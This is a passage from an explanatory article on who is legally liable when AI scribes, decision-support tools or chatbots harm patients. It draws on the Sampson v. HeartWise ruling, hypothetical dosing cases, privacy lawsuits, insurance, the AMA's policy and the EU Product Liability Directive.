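Sampson's report listed the ultrasound readings from his heart's main pumping chamber as normal. One of the doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the actual images while Sampson was alive. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner went through the report with him and told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by a congenital disease of the heart muscle. His widow sued the clinic, its doctors and HeartWise. A judge ended the whole case before trial, and she appealed.

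Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, writes that the developer in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* wasn't held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That was only part of the Alabama Supreme Court's reasoning in May 2023, and the court did not fully clear the company. Justia has the full opinion.

The licence did matter, because it gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court held that interpreting scans and referring patients to a specialist were the doctors' job, while HeartWise had to enter the readings correctly and use accurate rules in its software. The court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. But Sampson's widow did not allege, and had no evidence, that HeartWise had mistyped anything or that its rules were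 wrong.

Her lawyers argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the program negligently, but the complaint hadn't made that claim and neither of her experts supported it. Her own cardiologist blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old man through a program meant for people in their fifties. The court added that her allegations concerned medical care, which the state's malpractice law covers, and both sides agreed that this law didn't apply to HeartWise.

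The court did revive her fraud claim against the company. HeartWise had advertised its program as a comprehensive check, and a jury could find that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go. The court didn't decide whether the advertising was false. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, because they had never asked the trial judge to rule on them.

The ruling binds only Alabama's courts, but it suggests how a patient might sue the maker of an AI scribe. A licence can narrow a developer's responsibilities, but the developer must still properly meet those that remain. If a scribe turns a spoken "five" into "10 mg", the patient can allege the kind of fault that Sampson's widow did not. The patient would need to include that allegation in the original complaint and find an expert to support it.

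### A wrong dose in a signed note

Anna's doctor prescribed 5 mg but signed a draft note that listed 10 mg. If a colleague covering for the doctor renews the prescription from that note, and Anna takes 10 mg, faints and breaks her hip, she could sue both doctors, their employer and the vendor of the AI scribe.

To win against the doctor who signed the note, the patient has to show that a careful doctor would have corrected the dose, that the colleague relied on the note, and that the extra 5 mg caused her fall. Her case on the first point would be strong, because the doctor had chosen the dose that day. Computer logs might also show that the draft was open for only eight seconds. The colleague may share the blame for not checking the earlier prescription, but that wouldn't necessarily excuse the first doctor, because doctors write notes for colleagues to rely on.

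To win against the vendor, Anna has to prove that the software introduced the error, which requires the recording or the transcript. If these are kept for only 30 days, as at the network Aslim's team studied, a patient who sues a year later may be unable to show whether the doctor misspoke or the software transcribed the words incorrectly, and the doctor may be unable to blame the software. If the recording survives, Anna could argue that a safer design would have compared the draft with the prescription. The vendor would reply that it told doctors to check every draft.

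Lawyers and other experts expect clinicians to bear most of the blame. Medical Economics (2026) reports a warning that clinicians who accept AI output without careful review take on liability for whatever it contains. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) quotes experts who think clinicians will have to answer for errors in their notes whether or not they used AI.

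### Wrong advice that a doctor followed

Suppose an AI tool blames Anna's swollen ankles on her medication and recommends no tests. Her doctor agrees, and two weeks later she is in hospital with heart failure. To hold the doctor liable, Anna has to show that a careful doctor would have looked for heart failure anyway, not just that the advice was wrong. She will probably lose if the advice matched what most doctors would have done without AI, but if it departed from normal practice, the doctor can't easily use it as a defence.

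Causation may be harder to prove. If earlier treatment would have kept only 40% of such patients out of hospital, Anna can't show that the delay more likely than not caused her admission. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance, and there she might recover 40% of her losses.

Doctors also take a risk when they ignore the software, as clinicians in the Kenyan trial often appeared to do. In a lawsuit, every alert would be a dated record that the doctor had received a warning.

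The tool's developer could rely on a rule that courts created for drugs and devices, under which a maker that properly warns the doctor usually doesn't have to warn the patient. The rule doesn't excuse a bad design. American device law may also help the developer, because a tool can stay outside that law only if the doctor can review the basis for its advice, so the developer can argue that the doctor was supposed to check. But a tool outside device law lacks the protection from many state-law claims that the FDA's most demanding review gives to high-risk devices.

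### A chatbot that said to wait

No doctor was involved when a chatbot told Anna that her swelling could wait, so she may have nobody to sue for malpractice. If her clinic ran the chatbot, she could sue the clinic much as she could if a nurse had given the same advice by phone. Otherwise she would have to sue the chatbot's maker for negligence, a defective product or misleading advertising. She can save the conversation, which is better evidence than most patients whose notes were written by an AI scribe will have. She would still have to prove that proper advice would have sent her to hospital sooner, and that going sooner would have prevented the harm.

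The maker could say that Anna never mentioned being breathless, or that she accepted terms telling her not to rely on the chatbot for medical advice. It could also argue that a chatbot's words are speech, not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot a teenager had used before his suicide. The judge distinguished defects in the app from the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. Anna's case could be treated as either kind, because "It can wait" is a statement, but an app that never asks about breathlessness may have a design defect.

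Advertising may be easier to challenge, as it was in Alabama, and the states suing OpenAI also rely on how the company presented ChatGPT. A software company may have to pay more in damages than a doctor would, because many states cap what patients can recover for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, and those caps often protect only health care providers.

### What patients have sued over so far

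Brady reported in September 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Patients and hospitals often settle privately, and many patients never learn that an error in a note affected their care. AI scribes have also become common so recently that many possible claims are still within the time limit for suing.

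The known lawsuits are mainly about privacy. Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* describes a proposed class action in federal court against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. The families allege that, without proper consent, the hospital recorded visits with Abridge's scribe and sent the recordings to Abridge, which used them to improve its products. The parent who brought the case has two children who were treated there, including for mental health, and says nobody mentioned the scribe. The families want damages and an order to stop the hospital from using the scribe. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. The published account does not mention a wrong dose or diagnosis.

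An earlier suit, filed in November 2025, is closer to a case about an error in a clinical note. A patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego over its use of Abridge, alleging that his record falsely said he had agreed to be recorded. But he claims harm to his privacy, not his health.

Privacy claims are well suited to class actions because a hospital may have recorded thousands of patients in the same way, whereas each wrong dose causes a different injury. Privacy claims could also make claims over errors harder to prove, because a hospital that fears being sued over privacy has a reason to delete recordings quickly. The recording is a patient's best evidence that the software changed what the doctor said.

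### What malpractice insurance covers

A malpractice policy normally covers claims about a doctor's professional services, which include reviewing and signing notes. Unless the policy excludes AI, it should cover Anna's claim over the wrong dose, whether a person or AI wrote the draft.

Other policy terms can leave gaps in coverage. Malpractice policies commonly exclude liability that a doctor took on only by contract, so a practice that promised to indemnify a vendor might have to pay the vendor's losses itself. A claim over secret recordings may fall under cyber insurance instead. Many American policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a doctor who changes insurers needs to know whether the new policy excludes AI.

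Some insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI in policies other than malpractice insurance. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A small AI scribe company whose policy has such an exclusion might be unable to pay a large judgment. But Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, has said that its malpractice insurance covers the AI.

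Doctors in England face less financial risk because state-backed schemes pay most negligence claims against NHS hospitals and general practices. The medical regulator can still discipline a doctor who signs notes carelessly.

### What the American Medical Association wants

The AMA now asks for more than it did in 2023. Its principles that year, quoted in Medical Economics, called for doctors' liability to be limited and to follow "current legal approaches". In June 2026, it adopted a policy that AI tools should work at the direction of the treating physician and be subject to appropriate rules on liability, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

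In late October, the AMA published an issue brief that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that use AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA argues doctors shouldn't be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when so much is outside their control. The brief also targets the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

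Bettelheim reports that the AMA's November 2026 policy calls for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harm from tools they require doctors to use.

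That last demand divides doctors and hospitals. Both want developers to take responsibility for how well their systems work, but many hospitals choose the AI scribe their doctors use, so some of the doctors' liability would shift to the hospitals. Health insurers would also take on liability if they required a particular tool, but malpractice insurers would save money if vendors paid part of a claim.

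AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, is urging the FDA not to impose monitoring out of proportion to a product's risk. In Congress, the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from lawsuits in many cases where a professional used their product, provided the developers had published certain information about it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed that September, would do nearly the opposite by treating AI systems as products and letting people sue over defects.

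Patients' lawyers have long opposed limits on malpractice suits, and the AMA's plan gives them reason to worry because a patient who can't sue her doctor would have to prove a defect in software she has never seen, against a company that holds most of the evidence. If lawmakers shielded doctors as the AMA asks and also passed the RISE Act, some injured patients might have nobody to sue.

### The new European directive

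The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles several questions that remain open in the United States. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. It counts software as a product, including AI that runs on a remote server. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Doctors remain subject to each country's negligence law.

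Two provisions help patients when it is hard to prove what went wrong inside a model. Once the patient makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm if the patient shows that this is likely but, for technical reasons, would find it excessively difficult to prove.

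The directive would help Anna considerably if she lived in Germany. The scribe's vendor couldn't use a contract to exclude its liability to her. Her doctor's failure to catch the error wouldn't reduce what the vendor owed her, although the vendor could try to recover part of the money from the doctor. A court deciding whether the scribe was defective would consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it, which might include skimming the drafts.

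The chatbot is a harder case because the directive covers software but not information. Under the old rules, the EU's highest court held in 2021 that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health column had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's maker could argue that advice to wait is also just information. Anna would answer that the software produced the advice, and courts haven't yet settled the question. Britain, which has left the EU, still relies on a 1987 law that doesn't clearly cover software supplied on its own.

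### Should the person who signs carry the risk?

Under malpractice law, a doctor who did everything a careful colleague would have done has met the standard of care. The AMA's case rests on the complaint that whoever signs is liable, whether or not that person could have found the error, but the law doesn't require that. Bettelheim gives one of the AMA's examples, in which an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results and the doctor can't check what it used. If a careful doctor would have had no reason for suspicion, this doctor has a good defence under existing law.

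The complaint is stronger as a description of what happens in court. Jurors would see "10 mg" by itself, already knowing it was wrong, while the doctor saw it among 400 other words at the end of a long day. If the note also states that the doctor reviewed it, the doctor will struggle to explain why the error was easy to miss. Even doctors who win can spend years defending a lawsuit.

Research on how well reviewers catch errors may make these cases harder to decide. Doctors in Biro's simulation missed most of the planted errors in draft replies to patients. A defence lawyer could argue that missing an error that most doctors miss isn't careless. The patient's lawyer could reply that the law requires a careful review even if most doctors don't do one. Courts have occasionally found a profession's usual practice negligent, as Washington's Supreme Court did in 1974 with eye doctors' practice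 of not routinely testing younger patients for glaucoma.

The main objection to a liability shield is that doctors would have less reason to check. The evidence on malpractice law is mixed. Zabinski and Black found that preventable complications in hospitals rose after several states capped malpractice damages. Frakes and Gruber found that military patients who couldn't sue received somewhat less intensive care without measurably worse results. Neither study involved AI. Fear of a lawsuit also doesn't give doctors more time to check. Spending one more minute checking each of 20 notes a day would use up nearly all the time that practitioners in Afshar's trial saved on notes.

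The effect of the AMA's proposal would depend on what "as intended" means. If a scribe's instructions require doctors to review every draft, only those who did so would be protected, so doctors would still have a reason to check. But a vendor could abuse that rule by telling doctors to replay the recording for every dose, which hardly anyone would do. If the proposal instead covered anyone who used a scribe to write notes, a doctor could sign a note without reading it and still be protected.

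The present system weakens the vendor's incentive to prevent errors. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided", because the developer or the buyer is often better placed to deal with the problem. That is true of some errors. Only the vendor can stop its software from adding invented physical examinations to notes of phone calls, and only the hospital can give doctors time to review the notes. But a doctor who has just prescribed 5 mg is the best person to notice that the note says 10 mg.

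It would be fairer to hold each of them responsible for the errors they could reasonably have prevented. Courts could do much of this under existing law if they had the recording, the draft and the log of the doctor's edits. Hospitals would have to keep all three for as long as a patient can sue, usually years, and protect the recordings well enough to satisfy families like those in Dayton.
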